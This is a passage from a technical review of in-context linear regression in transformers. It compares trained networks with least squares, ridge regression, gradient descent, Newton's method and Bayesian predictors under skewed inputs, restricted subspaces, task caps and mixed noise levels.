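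Repeating a layer may also help. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) analyses a single linear attention layer that processes its own output several times before producing a prediction. More repetitions move the solution towards a generic gradient descent solver and improve results outside the training distribution, even though the training loss was already zero. A test on standard prompts would not detect this change.

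### Skewed prompts and full transformers

Garg and colleagues had already tried a range of altered prompts in 2022, on a full transformer trained only on standard Gaussian inputs. They

- skewed the input covariance,
- confined the inputs to a subspace,
- added noise to the labels,
- rescaled the inputs or the weights,
- drew all the examples from one orthant (a region where each coordinate has a fixed sign) and the query from anywhere,
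- made the query orthogonal to the examples, and
- used one of the examples as the query.

In the skewed prompts, the inputs' variance along the i-th randomly chosen direction was proportional to 1/i². With d = 20, this gives the covariance matrix a condition number of 400. The network's error rose but stayed close to that of least squares.

This result is stronger evidence against simple gradient methods than it may appear. If the variances still sum to 20, the largest is 12.5. The best single step for standard prompts of 40 examples has η = 1/61, and on a skewed prompt it would estimate the coefficient in the strongest direction at about 8.2 times its true value. Its error would exceed 600, while always predicting zero would give an error of 20. Several plain gradient steps could be even worse. Six steps with η set to the inverse of the largest eigenvalue typical of standard prompts would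 leave an error in the strongest direction about 1,300 times the size of the coefficient. A network that stays close to least squares must therefore adjust to the prompt's inputs in some way.

In later theoretical work, Zhang and colleagues found that the formula for a single linear layer agrees with many of the responses Garg and colleagues reported, such as the tolerance of new tasks. These responses include a failure on rescaled inputs, which affects both the linear layer and the full transformer but would not affect OLS. The transformer's resemblance to OLS on skewed prompts therefore does not extend to every change of covariance.

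Zhang and colleagues also trained full transformers, with d = 20 and prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. They trained some only on the identity covariance and others on the exponentially distributed variances described above. The full transformers handled new covariances better than the linear layer did, especially after training on varied ones. This fits the general observation in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that the learned rule depends strongly on the pretraining distribution. Because the two architectures behaved differently, results for one linear layer need to be tested separately on full transformers.

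### Newton's method and condition number 100

If full transformers adapt to each prompt's covariance, they might do so by inverting XᵀX. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that they do something close to this. Their main candidate is the iterative Newton method, which improves an estimate M of the inverse step by step:

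M₀ = αXᵀX, Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − Mₖ(XᵀX)Mₖ, with weights ŵ = MₖXᵀy.

In a direction with eigenvalue s, each iteration squares the missing fraction of the coefficient. After k iterations the method keeps

1 − (1 − αs²)^(2ᵏ).

Suppose XᵀX has a condition number of 100 and α is 1 divided by the square of its largest eigenvalue. Newton's method then takes 16 iterations to recover 99% of the coefficient along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, while gradient descent takes 459 steps.

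The two methods are closely related, however. If the iteration starts from M₀ = ηI instead, the missing fraction after k iterations is (1 − ηs)^(2ᵏ), the same as for gradient descent after 2ᵏ steps. A network's final output can therefore match both methods equally well, given enough gradient steps. The methods differ in how fast the prediction improves from layer to layer.

Fu and colleagues measured this on a 12-layer transformer with 8 attention heads per layer, trained the same way as Garg and colleagues' network, with d = 20 and up to 40 noise-free examples. They froze the trained network and fitted a new output layer to each of its layers to get a prediction from each one.

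They compared each layer with a candidate method using similarity of errors, which is the cosine of the angle between two predictors' error vectors, averaged over many sequences. An error vector lists a predictor's errors on one sequence after 1, 2, …, 40 examples. A similarity of 1 means that the two predictors' errors are proportional on every sequence. For each layer, they then found the number of iterations or steps of the candidate method that gave the highest similarity.

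On standard Gaussian inputs, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer between layers 3 and 9. The matching number of gradient steps grew roughly exponentially. They also tried conjugate gradient, a method that chooses its directions and step sizes from the prompt and needs a number of steps proportional to √κ instead of κ. These are the best matches for four of the layers, with the similarity in brackets:

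| Layer | Newton iterations | Gradient steps | Conjugate gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 50 (0.946) | 7 (0.957) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | about 250 (0.974) | 12–18 (0.982) |
| 8 | 16–19 (0.988) | 400 or more (0.982) | 24–34 (0.990) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 900 or more (0.986) | 37 or more (0.994) |

Fu and colleagues then trained and tested a network on ill-conditioned inputs. Ten of the variances were 100 and the other ten were 1, and each sequence had its own random set of directions. Because the directions change, training cannot find a useful fixed preconditioner. By symmetry, the best fixed matrix for a single step is a multiple of the identity. With 40 examples, that step recovers 78% of the coefficient in the strong directions and less than 1% in the weak ones.

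| Layer | Newton iterations | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 (0.977) | 600–800 (0.978) |
| 7 | 18 (0.982) | about 2,300 (0.984) |
| 12 | 20–21 (0.988) | 3,000 (0.986) |

The final layer matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on standard inputs, but gradient descent now needed thousands of steps to match it. This result is the best evidence in this group of experiments against plain gradient descent in full transformers, because twelve layers that each take one plain gradient step could not produce it.

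The evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. Its similarity is only 0.002 higher than gradient descent's at the last layer, and slightly lower at layers 6 and 7. On standard inputs, conjugate gradient scores a little higher than Newton's method at all four layers in the table. Fu and colleagues reject conjugate gradient because it would need more and more steps per layer to keep up with the network. Their argument therefore depends almost entirely on the rate of improvement rather than on which method has the highest similarity.

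The scores are so close because of how they are measured. With standard inputs and fewer than 20 examples, no method can determine w, and even OLS has a mean squared error of 20 − t after t examples. All good methods share these large errors, which dominate the error vector. In the ill-conditioned data, the strong directions account for 99% of the variance of the labels, so the weak directions, where the methods differ most, have little effect on the scores. Comparing the kept fraction in each direction would be more sensitive.

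Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximately implement some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They found a similar linear match with BFGS, which also builds up an estimate of the inverse.

They also proved that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers. That construction would need 29 layers for 21 iterations, but the trained network had 12, so whatever method it uses takes fewer layers.

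*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation for how linear transformers compare with Newton's method. One linear attention layer can raise its input matrix to the third power, and two layers can raise it to the ninth. Two iterations of the ordinary Newton method reach only the seventh power, while two of a third-order version, which cubes the relative error at each iteration, reach the seventeenth. A linear transformer should therefore be able to slightly outperform the ordinary method but not match the third-order one.

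They trained linear attention networks of one to six layers on problems with d = 10 and 50 examples, and the outputs did fall between the two. Adding layers beyond four brought little improvement, which they attribute to training difficulties. They also varied one coordinate of the query and held the rest fixed. The output followed Newton's method fairly well within ±14.9, a range that covered at least 99% of the training values. Outside that range, the networks no longer reproduced the underlying linear function. Every candidate is linear in the query, so none describes the networks there.

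Later work has narrowed the disagreement but has not settled on one algorithm. Fu and colleagues note in a revised version of their paper that Vladymyrov and others (2024) found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and converges as fast as Newton's method. They count this as support for their claim, but a defender of gradient descent could reasonably do the same. Both sides can agree that plain gradient descent with one step per layer is too slow.

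A much smaller network also matched more gradient steps than its size seems to allow. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), the trained network had a test error of 0.000058, comparable to that of four well-tuned gradient steps. The network was smaller than the one known to implement even two steps, and the paper concludes that it seems too simple to implement four. The companion paper, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, tested only queries from the training distribution and left other queries to future work.

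### Inputs with one nonzero coordinate

Skewed Gaussian inputs still mix all the directions together, and the eigenvalues vary randomly between prompts. Sparse inputs let an experimenter control the eigenvalues exactly. If each input has one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, each label is one entry of w, plus any noise.

With these inputs, XᵀX is diagonal, and its j-th diagonal entry is nⱼ, the number of examples in which coordinate j is nonzero. The j-th entry of Xᵀy is the sum of those examples' labels. If the query also has its 1 at coordinate j, the prediction is the j-th entry of ŵ, which is the mean of those labels multiplied by the predictor's shrinkage factor at eigenvalue s = nⱼ. The experimenter chooses nⱼ. For ridge regression, the factor is nⱼ/(nⱼ + λ). The table gives the factors for λ = 1 and η = 1/16.

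| Predictor | Seen once | Seen 4 times | Seen 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| One gradient step, η = 1/16 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Four gradient steps, η = 1/16 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

A plot of the output against nⱼ, with the mean label held constant, therefore shows which rule the model follows. OLS gives a flat line, ridge regression gives a curve that levels off, and one gradient step gives a straight line through the origin. A preconditioner that treats the coordinates separately changes the slope of this line from one coordinate to another, but the line stays straight. A single prompt can include coordinates with many different counts, so the experimenter can trace the whole curve without changing the prompt length.

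The test also clearly separates ridge regression from OLS, which standard prompts barely do. In the setting of Raventós and colleagues (λ = σ² = 0.25, τ = 1), the two predictions for a coordinate seen once differ by a fifth of the label. The squared difference averages 0.05, more than ten times its per-dimension value on standard prompts.

The same prompts allow a second check. Changing the labels for one coordinate should not change the prediction for another under OLS, ridge regression or plain gradient descent, because XᵀX has no entries linking the two. It generally would change the finite-pool Bayes predictor's prediction, because the new labels alter the weights that predictor gives to whole tasks.

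Such prompts lie outside the training distribution of a network trained on Gaussian inputs, so an odd-shaped curve might only mean that the network handles unfamiliar inputs badly. A standard Gaussian input in 20 dimensions typically has a length of about 4.5, while these have a length of 1. Setting the nonzero coordinate to √20 would restore the usual length, but it would also multiply the eigenvalues by 20. Ridge regression with λ = 1 would then keep 0.95 of the OLS estimate after a single example, and most of the difference between the two would disappear.

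Training on sparse inputs avoids this problem. With tasks from N(0, I), a large network that reaches a low loss would follow the ridge curve whatever algorithm it uses, as it would on standard prompts. Smaller networks would be more informative, because the limits of their architecture should affect the curve.

For one layer of linear attention of the kind analysed above, the expected result is easy to work out. Suppose that each prompt has 32 examples spread at random over 8 coordinates, and that σ² = 1. Each coordinate then appears 4 times on average, and the mean of nⱼ² is 19.5. The layer can only multiply the sum of the labels by a constant a, and the value that minimizes the expected error is

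a = 4 / (19.5 + 4) = 0.17.

The layer would multiply the mean label by 0.17 for a coordinate seen once, 0.68 for one seen 4 times and 2.7 for one seen 16 times. Ridge regression would multiply it by 0.50, 0.80 and 0.94. Plotted against the count, the layer's factors form a straight line, which should bend towards the ridge curve as layers are added. The curve at each depth could be compared with those for k gradient steps or k Newton iterations.

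The main experiments on in-context regression, by Garg, Akyürek, Raventós, Fu, Zhang and their colleagues, all used dense Gaussian inputs. Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on "sparse linear functions", but the weight vector had few nonzero entries while the inputs remained dense, so the prompts do not isolate single coordinates.

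## Inputs and tasks outside the training subspace

Skewed training data still vary at least slightly in every direction. A harsher test leaves some directions out of training and then uses them in the test prompts. OLS and ridge regression treat all directions alike, so a network that ran either one would still work on directions absent from training.

Ridge regression's predictions don't change when the same rotation R is applied to every input in a prompt, including the query, and the labels are kept. XᵀX becomes RXᵀXRᵀ and Xᵀy becomes RXᵀy, so the ridge weights change from ŵ to Rŵ, and the prediction (Rŵ)·(Rx) equals ŵ·x. The same holds for OLS and for plain gradient descent with any number of steps, whose weights are a polynomial in XᵀX times Xᵀy. Since a rotation can map any ten-dimensional subspace onto any other, these methods have the same average error on both if the tasks come from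 N(0, I). Preconditioned gradient descent lacks this symmetry because its fixed matrix can weight some directions more than others. The Bayes-optimal predictor has the symmetry only if the prior is also unchanged by rotation.

### Inputs from half of the space

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, ran this test on a 12-layer transformer with d = 20, 40 examples per prompt and noise-free labels. The tasks came from N(0, I), and the training inputs were Gaussian vectors projected onto a random ten-dimensional subspace. After training, they tested the network on new prompts with inputs from this subspace, its orthogonal complement and the whole space.

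On the training subspace, the network did about as well as OLS when there were too few examples to determine the answer. It failed on the orthogonal subspace and the whole space, although OLS solves those prompts exactly after 10 and 20 examples respectively. Training for up to three times as long made no appreciable difference, and a network trained with noisy labels also struggled on the orthogonal subspace.

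Hill and colleagues then blended the two kinds of input. Write P for the matrix that projects onto the training subspace. Each blended input was

t·Px + (1 − t)·(I − P)x,

with t between 0 and 1. The error grew gradually as t fell from 1 to 0, so the network had no sharp boundary between prompts it could and could not handle.

The network also doesn't run OLS on just the part of each input that lies in the training subspace, because its errors differed from those of a control that does. The control runs OLS on inputs projected onto the training subspace, with the original labels, so the part of each label that comes from the ignored directions acts as noise. At t = ½ this noise has an average variance of 2.5, and after 40 examples the control's expected error is 2.5 × (1 + 10/29) = 3.4, compared with 5 for always predicting zero.

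They also report that, on prompts like those used in training, the error of OLS was several orders of magnitude below the network's once the examples outnumbered the dimensions. They conclude that transformers do not emulate least squares even on familiar data. That is right for exact least squares, but this gap alone does not rule out approximate methods. With noise-free labels, OLS is wrong only by rounding error, so any approximate method will look orders of magnitude worse. Their ridge baseline was also that much worse than OLS, and gradient descent stopped after a few steps would be too.

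### Two directions in the final layer

Hill and colleagues looked for signs of the failure inside the network. For each prompt, they collected the hidden vectors at the input positions, just before the final readout, and computed the main directions in which these vectors varied. On training-type prompts, two directions dominated and were nearly the same across prompts. On orthogonal prompts, the vectors varied along more directions, which changed between prompts.

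They call the stable pair a "spectral signature" and built a detector from it. They measured how closely each prompt's two leading directions matched a reference pair, fitted a Gaussian to these scores for training-type prompts, and checked whether new prompts fell inside its 95% region. On average, 94% of training-type prompts fell inside it, compared with 19% of orthogonal prompts. For a network trained on the whole space, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the signature depends on what the network was trained on rather than on the particular subspace.

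Prompts with a clear signature also had lower errors, but the correlation pools both kinds of prompt, so it may largely reflect the difference between them. The signature is weak evidence about the algorithm because the readout extracts a single number from the last hidden vector, and a network using any of the candidate methods could concentrate its final representations in a few directions.

### What the failure rules out

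Given the symmetry argument, the main result is strong evidence that the network does not implement a general-purpose algorithm. The result rules out OLS, ridge regression and plain gradient descent, with any number of steps, as descriptions of what the whole network computes.

The Bayesian account is harder to refute, because a network can be Bayes-optimal for its training distribution and still fail off the subspace. With tasks from N(0, I) and no noise, the Bayes-optimal predictor is OLS on every prompt. But when the inputs lie in the training subspace, the labels depend only on Pw, the part of the task inside it. A prior N(0, P), under which tasks have no other part, would therefore produce the same distribution of training prompts and give the same predictions on them. On orthogonal prompts, N(0, I) gives OLS, while N(0, P) always gives zero, with an average error of 10.

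This keeps the Bayesian account from being refuted but does not support it. The projected-OLS control is the Bayes-optimal predictor for N(0, P) in the limit of small noise, and the network's predictions did not match it either.

The failure may also come from the learned embedding matrix, which the transformer first applies to each input. Under plain gradient descent, every update to this matrix is a sum of terms gxᵀ, where g is a gradient vector and x a training input. If all the training inputs lie in one subspace, these updates never change how the matrix acts on orthogonal directions. The optimizer in this experiment, AdamW, rescales each entry's update separately, so it can change that action, but the training loss doesn't depend on it. The later layers would then receive largely arbitrary vectors for the new directions, and could fail even if they contained a good regression solver.

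### Restricting the tasks instead

Restricting the tasks instead of the inputs removes that explanation. Training tasks come from N(0, P), while inputs come from N(0, I) and so train the embedding matrix in all 20 dimensions. This test also separates the candidate predictors differently. The table gives their expected errors after 40 noise-free examples, for tasks whose squared length averages 10, so always predicting zero would give an error of 10.

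| Predictor | Task in the training subspace | Task in the orthogonal subspace |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| One plain gradient step, best η | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| One preconditioned step | 2.2 | 11.5 |
| Bayes-optimal for N(0, P) | 0 | 13.4 |

One step of plain gradient descent is inaccurate, and equally so in both subspaces. The best preconditioner for these tasks multiplies directions in the training subspace by 1/(n + 1 + 10) and all others by zero, so it discards an orthogonal task. The Bayes-optimal predictor for N(0, P), again in the limit of small noise, runs OLS on the projected inputs. An orthogonal task's labels act as pure noise for this predictor, and fitting them makes it less accurate than predicting zero. A finite-pool Bayes predictor also fails, because an average of tasks in the training subspace stays in that subspace.

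Hill and colleagues found nearly the same pattern as with restricted inputs. The network did well on tasks in the training subspace and badly on orthogonal ones, and its error rose gradually for blends of the two. These results agree with the last two rows of the table and contradict the first three.

Their most telling result on this point comes from prompts like those used in training. If the tasks lie in a known q-dimensional subspace, q noise-free examples are enough to determine w. OLS does not use the subspace and needs 20 examples, so with q = 10 its error after 10 examples is still 5 on average. They trained networks with q equal to 5, 10 and 15, and each network's error levelled off after about q examples. The networks had therefore learned the restricted prior, and unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the departure from OLS.

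They also recovered the network's implicit weight vector, using the same kind of linear fit as Akyürek and colleagues. Its average length was 0.35 within the training subspace and 0.04 outside it. This fits the same account, but it is evidence against OLS only if the prompts' tasks had a sizeable component outside the subspace, which the paper does not specify.

### Tasks at an angle to the training subspace

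An orthogonal task is the extreme case. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, worked out what happens in between for one layer of linear attention. The training tasks come from an r-dimensional subspace, and the test tasks from another one tilted away from it by an angle θ in each of its r dimensions. When the training and test prompts are long, the trained layer's prediction approaches x·Pw. Projection keeps a fraction cos θ of the test task's length and loses a perpendicular part of relative length sin θ. The error is therefore

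r sin²θ + σ².

With r = 5 and no noise, the error is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, where the layer does no better than predicting zero. A six-layer GPT-2-style transformer with d = 20 had the same errors once it received enough examples, so the formula is not limited to linear attention. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2025) derives a similar description of the linear layer when training data are limited. For long prompts, the main part of the layer's prediction is a one-step estimate projected onto the training subspace, and the finite training set adds noise. The derivation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but simulations agreed closely with it.

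Kwon and colleagues next drew each training task from one of two perpendicular subspaces. Although no training task combined the two, the linear layer learned to project onto their joint span and handled test tasks at every angle between them. For r = 5 and no noise, their theorem guarantees an error below 0.1 if the training prompts have at least 540 examples and the test prompts are no shorter. The GPT-2-style transformer's error also fell almost to zero at all angles as the prompts got longer.

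The two transformer results are hard to reconcile with a Bayesian account. If the prior puts every task in one subspace or the other, the Bayes-optimal predictor must choose between them. At 45° it would lose half of the task's squared length, leaving an error of about 2.5, but the transformer's error was close to zero. The experiments actually gave the training tasks a tiny variance of 10⁻⁵ in every direction. Under that prior, exact Bayesian inference recovers any noise-free task after 20 examples, so it would succeed between the two subspaces. But it would also succeed at any angle to a single training subspace, where the transformer failed. Least squares within the span of the training tasks accounts for both results, while neither prior does.

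Going from one subspace to two also increases the span from five dimensions to ten, so the comparison is not evidence that mixing subspaces helps in itself. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, a follow-up by Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), allows the subspaces to overlap and compares the mixture with a single Gaussian over the same span. The mixture made training faster, but generalization again extended throughout the span and not outside it.

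### Training tasks from part of a sphere

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the span of the training tasks could explain why transformers sometimes seem to generalize beyond those tasks. For full transformers, though, training on tasks that span the space is not always enough for generalization. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025), the training tasks were unit vectors within an angle φ of a fixed vector v, which form a cap on the sphere. Even a narrow cap spans the whole space, because its tasks vary in all directions.

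They trained one ten-layer transformer for each φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, with d = 10 and 50 examples per prompt, and tested each on bands of tasks at different angles from v. With φ below about 120°, the networks predicted well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, they predicted about equally well on the entire sphere. Label noise with σ² = 0.25 moved this threshold to about 135°.

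A cap of 120° covers 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions but only 75% in three, and the boundary was near 120° in both cases. It was also the same in networks with two, three and ten layers. Goddard and colleagues do not derive the angle from theory.

The specialized networks on the narrow side of the boundary rule out more candidate predictors than the subspace experiments did. OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero, with or without a preconditioner, all multiply Xᵀy by a matrix that does not depend on the labels. Flipping the sign of every label therefore flips the sign of their predictions, and their average error is the same on the task −w as on w. A network whose predictions matched one of these methods and were accurate near v would be equally accurate near −v, but networks trained on narrow caps did badly near −v. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the cap also fails there,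 because it can only average tasks from the cap. Like that predictor, the specialized networks also predicted better than OLS inside the cap when given few examples.

Results for caps wider than the boundary are evidence against the same Bayesian predictor. Its estimate ŵ is an average of tasks in the cap. If all of those tasks are within 120° of v, then ŵ·v is at least cos 120° = −0.5, so the squared distance from ŵ to the task −v is at least 0.25. Trained networks did better than the Bayes-optimal predictor on such tasks and performed similarly to OLS, although their error did not reach exactly zero after ten examples. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior, if any, would reproduce this behaviour.

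In a larger experiment they trained 480 networks, varying φ together with the number of distinct training tasks. They counted a network as generalizing if its error was below 1% of the maximum possible, which for tasks on the far side of the sphere means below 0.04. The networks fell into three groups:

- some failed on new tasks even inside the cap,
- some generalized inside the cap only, and
- some generalized to the whole sphere.

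The angle needed for the whole sphere depended on the number of tasks, so 120° is not a universal constant.

To explain the apparent conflict with Hill's results, Goddard and colleagues suggest that Hill's networks failed because the test tasks had zero inner product with every training task. A more specific explanation is that a network trained on a cap must estimate all ten components of w to reach a low training loss, whereas one trained on a subspace can ignore every component outside it without increasing the loss. When Goddard and colleagues restricted the inputs to a cap instead of the tasks, they again found a transition, at about 105°, but it was much noisier.

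### How strongly training covers each direction

Training tasks can vary only a little in some directions, which are then neither missing from training nor fully represented. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the error of one linear attention layer for any covariances of the training and test tasks, in the limit of many dimensions. One part of the error depends on the test tasks only through their overall size. The other part measures misalignment, and it is large when the test tasks vary most in the directions where the training tasks varied least.

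A simple approximation to the misalignment is the test variance divided by the training variance, averaged over directions. If the training variances are 1.9 and 0.1 and the test variances are the same, the average is 1. Swapping the two test variances raises it to 9.5. If the test tasks vary in a direction where the training tasks did not, the average is infinite. The full formula also accounts for the prompt length, the label noise and the limited number of training tasks, all of which affect how well the layer can learn the weaker directions.

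Letey and colleagues tested the measure on a two-layer transformer with softmax attention, d = 20 and 40 examples. Across many test covariances, the measure's rank correlation with the network's error was 0.99. The simple ratio's was 0.96, so the experiment supports the general pattern better than the exact formula. The pattern can still separate some candidates. With Gaussian inputs of equal variance, the error of OLS is the same for every task, and the errors of ridge regression and plain gradient descent depend only on the length of the task vector. None of them does worse on a task because its direction was weak in training.

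Matching the training tasks to the expected test tasks is not always best. In the linear model, when training includes few distinct tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks occupy can reduce the test error, because the layer learns a few directions well instead of many poorly. The tails of the task distribution involve a similar trade-off. In regression experiments with 64 examples per prompt, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that training distributions with more extreme tasks gave worse predictions under small shifts in the tasks and better ones under large shifts.

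## Changed and mixed noise levels

The tests so far changed the inputs or the tasks. Changing the label noise tests whether a predictor always shrinks the least-squares weights by the same amount or adjusts the shrinkage to the noise in the prompt.

### Changing the noise after training

Take a direction in which XᵀX has eigenvalue s and the task has prior variance τ². If a predictor keeps a fraction a of the OLS coefficient, and the labels have noise variance σ², its mean squared error in that direction is

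(1 − a)²τ² + a²σ²/s.

The first term is the error from shrinking the true coefficient, and the second is the error from the noise that remains after shrinkage. Their sum is smallest at a = s/(s + σ²/τ²), which is the ridge factor with penalty σ²/τ².

Suppose s = 4, τ = 1 and the training noise has variance 0.25. The best factor is then 4/4.25 = 0.94. If the test noise has variance 4, the best factor falls to 4/8 = 0.5.

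| Predictor | Factor at noise 0.25 | Factor at noise 4 | Error at noise 0.25 | Error at noise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1 | 1 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.059 | 0.89 |
| Two gradient steps, η = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.155 | 0.54 |
| Ridge told the true noise | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.50 |

OLS never shrinks its estimate, and ridge regression with a penalty learned in training keeps the same shrinkage factor when the noise changes. For gradient descent the factor is 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ, which depends on the step size η and the number of steps k but not on the labels. Two steps happen to shrink the estimate a lot, so they do badly at the training noise level and nearly optimally at the higher one. Low error on noisy prompts is therefore not evidence that a network adapts to the noise, which would require its shrinkage factor to change with the noise level.

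This test cannot separate ridge regression from Bayesian prediction if the network saw only one noise level in training, because the two are then the same function on every prompt. Both keep λ = 0.25 however scattered the labels are. If such a network lowered its factor on noisier prompts, that would be evidence against both descriptions.

Noisier labels slightly widen the gaps between the other candidates. In the example, the squared difference between OLS and ridge regression rises from 0.0037 to 0.0069.

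### The Bayes predictor for a mixture

Training on several noise levels does separate the two. Let each prompt have one of K noise variances σ₁², …, σ_K², with probabilities π₁, …, π_K. All labels in a prompt share the same variance, and the prompt does not state which one it is. The Bayes-optimal weights average over the possibilities:

ŵ = Σₖ qₖŵₖ, with ŵₖ = (XᵀX + λₖI)⁻¹Xᵀy and λₖ = σₖ²/τ².

Here qₖ is the posterior probability of noise level k, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to πₖ p(y | X, σₖ). To get this likelihood, average over all the tasks that could have produced the labels:

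p(y | X, σₖ) = ∫ p(y | X, w, σₖ) p(w) dw.

The integrand is proportional to σₖ⁻ⁿ times the exponential that gave the ridge solution earlier. Completing the square turns its exponent into

−[Jₖ + (w − ŵₖ)ᵀ(XᵀX + λₖI)(w − ŵₖ)] / 2σₖ²,

where Jₖ = ‖Xŵₖ − y‖² + λₖ‖ŵₖ‖² is the lowest value the ridge objective can reach. Integrating over w contributes a factor proportional to σₖᵈ / √det(XᵀX + λₖI), so

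qₖ ∝ πₖ · σₖ^(−(n − d)) · det(XᵀX + λₖI)^(−1/2) · exp(−Jₖ/2σₖ²).

The exponential penalizes noise levels too small to account for the scatter in the labels, while the other factors penalize large noise levels, which spread probability over many label vectors that did not occur.

Since Jₖ also equals ‖y‖² − yᵀXŵₖ, the weights depend on the sum of the squared labels. OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent use the labels only through Xᵀy. A direct test would therefore change the labels while keeping X and Xᵀy the same.

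For example, let a one-dimensional prompt have four inputs equal to 1 and the labels 1 − r, 1 − r, 1 + r and 1 + r. XᵀX and Xᵀy both equal 4 for every r, so the OLS weight is always 1. Let τ = 1 and the noise variances 0.25 and 4 be equally likely. The table also includes adaptive ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the noise variance as the sum of squared OLS residuals divided by n − d and uses this estimate to set λ.

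| Predictor | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Two gradient steps, η = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Adaptive ridge | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Bayes predictor for the mixture | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The Bayes predictor gives the lower noise level a probability of 0.92, 0.51 and 0.04 in the three prompts, and its estimate moves from one ridge solution to the other. Adaptive ridge regression changes more slowly because it does not use the fact that only two noise levels exist. In higher dimensions, an experimenter can run the same test by adding to the labels any vector perpendicular to the columns of X. Short prompts are the most useful because, with many examples, the noise level is easy to infer and both adaptive methods approach ridge regression with the correct penalty.

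The training loss alone can also reveal adaptation. If a predictor computes ŵ = By, where the matrix B may depend on the inputs but not on the labels, its expected squared error is a constant plus a multiple of σ². The average error over a mixture of noise levels then depends on σ² only through its mean, so the best such predictor is ridge regression with λ = E[σ²]/τ². A network with lower error on the mixture must respond to the labels nonlinearly, which rules out OLS, ridge regression with any fixed λ, and gradient descent with any number of steps, with or without a fixed preconditioner.

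### Selecting a ridge penalty by validation

A transformer does not have to compute the weights qₖ to do well on a mixture. Bai and colleagues constructed one that chooses a penalty as a statistician might, by holding some examples back:

1. Markers in the input divide the examples into a training part and a validation part.
2. The first layers compute K ridge solutions from the training part, one for each penalty. They do this by gradient descent, with separate attention heads for each solution.
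3. An attention layer computes the squared error of each solution on the validation part.
4. The last layers output a weighted average of the solutions whose validation error is within a small tolerance of the lowest.

They proved that the error of this network exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by at most about (log K / n)^(1/3), up to constants and logarithmic factors. The bound holds both at each noise level and on average. Reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times as many examples. Any excess error comes from differences between the network's predictions and the Bayes predictor's, so the two must make similar predictions on long prompts.

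The candidates are not mutually exclusive, since the same network in this construction runs gradient descent, outputs a combination of ridge solutions and is approximately Bayes-optimal. A test could still distinguish validation from exact Bayesian averaging. Moving an example from the training part to the validation part changes the result of validation, while the Bayesian formula for qₖ treats all the examples alike.

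Bai and colleagues trained three GPT-2-style networks with d = 20 and tasks from N(0, I/20): one on noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, one on noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one on both. The ratio σ²/τ² is 0.2 at the lower noise level and 5 at the higher, so the correct factors for an eigenvalue of 4 are 0.95 and 0.44, close to those in the first example.

Each of the two single-level networks was nearly optimal at its own noise level and worse than optimal at the other, as expected if each network applies a fixed penalty. The effect should be large. The following table uses the Marchenko–Pastur law to approximate the expected errors of ridge regression after 20 examples. The errors exclude the noise in the query's own label, and always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

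| Noise for which λ is set | Error at σ = 0.1 | Error at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Mean variance of the two | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Ridge regression with a penalty set for the lower noise level does worse than predicting zero at the higher level. The networks did worse than optimal at the noise level they had not seen in training, which shows that they had not learned to adjust fully to new noise levels but does not prove that they followed these particular ridge solutions.

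The network trained on both noise levels matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty for each level at every prompt length up to 40. After 20 examples it outperformed ridge regression with any fixed penalty, so by the argument above its predictions must have depended nonlinearly on the labels. Twenty examples in 20 dimensions are enough to infer the noise level, even though OLS then fits the labels exactly and leaves no residuals. In about six of the 20 directions, the task contributes less variance to the labels than noise with σ = 0.5 does, so the size of the labels in those directions indicates the noise level.

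Bai and colleagues obtained a similar result with a 12-layer network of the type used in their proofs, with a different activation function in its attention layers. They list four noise levels for its training mixture, from 0.1 to 1, and report its performance at 0.1 and 0.5. Neither experiment shows whether a trained network uses validation, Bayesian weights or something else. The sweep by Akyürek and colleagues could not have shown adaptation, because they considered one noise level at a time.

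### Noise adaptation in linear attention

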